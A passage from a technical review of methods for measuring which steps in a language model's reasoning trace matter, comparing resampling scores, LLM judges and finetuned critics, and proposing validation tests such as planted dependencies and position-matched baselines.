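Bogdan and colleagues' description also simplifies the trace. It places the resolution of the conflict at sentence 66, but sentence 68 again gives an argument for 20 bits, and sentence 71 raises the question of which answer is correct. Rollouts don't all reach the same answer until after sentence 73.

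One chosen example can show that a method can find something a reader can check, such as the link between the two remarks about leading zeros, but not how often it does so. The 74 sentences in the published transcript form 2,701 pairs, so a reader who knows the story can probably find five peaks that fit it. A fairer test would mix the real peaks with random pairs the same distance apart and ask someone who hasn't seen the scores to pick out the real ones.

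Resampling from sentence 42 would test this explanation. If noticing the discrepancy causes the model to repeat the conversion, it should repeat the conversion less often in rollouts where it doesn't notice the discrepancy.

### Predicting importance from the text

These methods would be unnecessary if a step's importance could be judged from the text alone. Du and colleagues tested this by asking four Qwen models to judge solutions from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off. Each judge received the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and rated the step's self-advantage from −1 to 1. The prompt doesn't mark where in the response the step occurs, so two steps with identical wording in the same response produce identical input.

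They scored each judge by ranking the steps by its ratings and computing precision and recall at each point down the list. Precision is the share of the steps so far that really are consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps found so far. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly the share of steps that are consequential, or about 0.02, for a random one.

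Even a perfect judge couldn't reach 1, because the labels come from noisy rollouts. Du and colleagues therefore estimated a noise ceiling. They split the rollouts at each point in half, ranked the steps using one half, and scored that ranking against labels from the other half. The ceiling was about 0.6. This estimate is cautious, because a judge that knew the true advantages would rank the steps without noise and could score higher.

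The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 on the five main problem sets and 0.080 on a sixth. Larger judges did better than smaller ones, but only when Du and colleagues asked them for the advantage directly. When they instead asked for the probability of reaching the final answer before and after each step and took the difference, judges of every size performed at chance.

The finetuned models described earlier, called critics, started from the same four models. They did much better than the judges, mainly on responses with wrong answers.

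| Final answer | Random ranking | Critics | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | about 0.02 | 0.28–0.30 | about 0.6 |
| Correct | about 0.02 | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

For wrong answers, the critics' precision is near the ceiling when they flag the top 0.5% of steps, but falls to about half the ceiling when they flag 2%. On long traces from thinking mode, the critics scored only 0.037 to 0.066 on the problem set they were trained on, where the ceiling was lower, at about 0.3.

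The contrast between correct and wrong answers depends on what the critics predict. When Du and colleagues had critics predict a step's effect on the probability of a correct answer, the critics did at least as well on correct responses as on wrong ones, relative to chance. This fits the earlier suggestion that statements of the final answer make wrong answers look easy under self-advantage.

Du and colleagues conclude that the text may contain little *usable* information about a step's importance. The word "usable" matters because a rollout uses only the text and the model that continues it, so these two completely determine the advantage. The experiment shows only that another model can't easily work out the advantage in one reading. The training data came from only 150 problems, with ten responses to each, and larger critics did hardly better than small ones, so more varied data might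 help more than a larger model. For now, anyone who picks out the important steps of a correct solution by reading it is likely to miss most of them.

### Testing methods without a ground truth

These comparisons are all between one score and another, because nobody has an independent record of which steps a model relied on. Researchers can only observe the model or intervene on it, and different kinds of intervention measure different kinds of effect. Human labels can't supply the missing record because they can measure only how plausible an attribution seems to people.

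Advantage has a true value, which more rollouts would estimate more closely, so the high replication rate in Du and colleagues' split-half test is good evidence that they measure it reliably. But even a reliable measurement of advantage may not show which steps the solution needs. Their simulations don't settle this either, because they test the statistics and not whether the steps with high advantage are the ones the solution needs.

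#### Planted dependencies

A closer test would build a known dependence into a real trace. Suppose the prompt tells a model to choose a number from 2 to 9, remark on it, and answer with its square. The model writes "I'll choose 7", then "7 is a prime number", then "7 × 7 = 49". If it chooses 7 in 30% of rollouts and always squares correctly, the first sentence has an advantage of 0.70 for the answer 49 and the others have none. The researcher also knows that the remark repeats the 7, so a suppression score should be much higher when both sentences are blocked than when only the first is.

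This test avoids off-policy text because the model writes every word itself, but it mostly tests whether a method can follow a copied number. A question such as "How many whole numbers are there between 3 and 9?" would test whether a method can follow a decision, because the answer is 5 or 7 depending on whether the model decides to count the end points. A method that failed on such short traces would be hard to trust on longer ones, though success would not guarantee that it works on a trace of 144 sentences.

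#### Matched position baselines

A step's position can mislead researchers even when the correct step is labeled. Research on AI agent failures uses traces in which people have marked the step that caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the marked step's position as the main confound in this research and reports each result as a gain over a baseline that uses only position. For example, if always guessing the first step is right 20% of the time, a method with 25% accuracy gains only 5 points.

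The same idea would work for the correlations above. A researcher could shuffle the suppression scores among pairs of sentences that are the same distance apart and at a similar point in the trace, then recalculate their correlation with the resampling scores. If the correlation stayed near .20, position would explain the agreement, and if it fell to zero, the agreement would reflect more than position. Both matrices already exist, so this would take almost no compute.

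#### Predicting new interventions

A score that reflects real influence should also predict the results of interventions not used to calculate it. Wei and colleagues' perturbation curves partly test this by deleting several steps together, but the scores they test also come from deletions. Bulut's restarts are a different kind of intervention, but they evaluate everything written so far rather than a single step.

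A developer who wants to find the fault in a wrong solution could best test the methods by repairing the steps they select. The developer would take traces with wrong answers, use each method to select one step, and resample that step until the model writes a version without the error. For comparison, the developer would also resample a step at a similar position that the method ranked low. A method is useful for this purpose if repairing the steps it selects leads to more correct answers than resampling the low-ranked ones, whether or not its scores agree with another method's.
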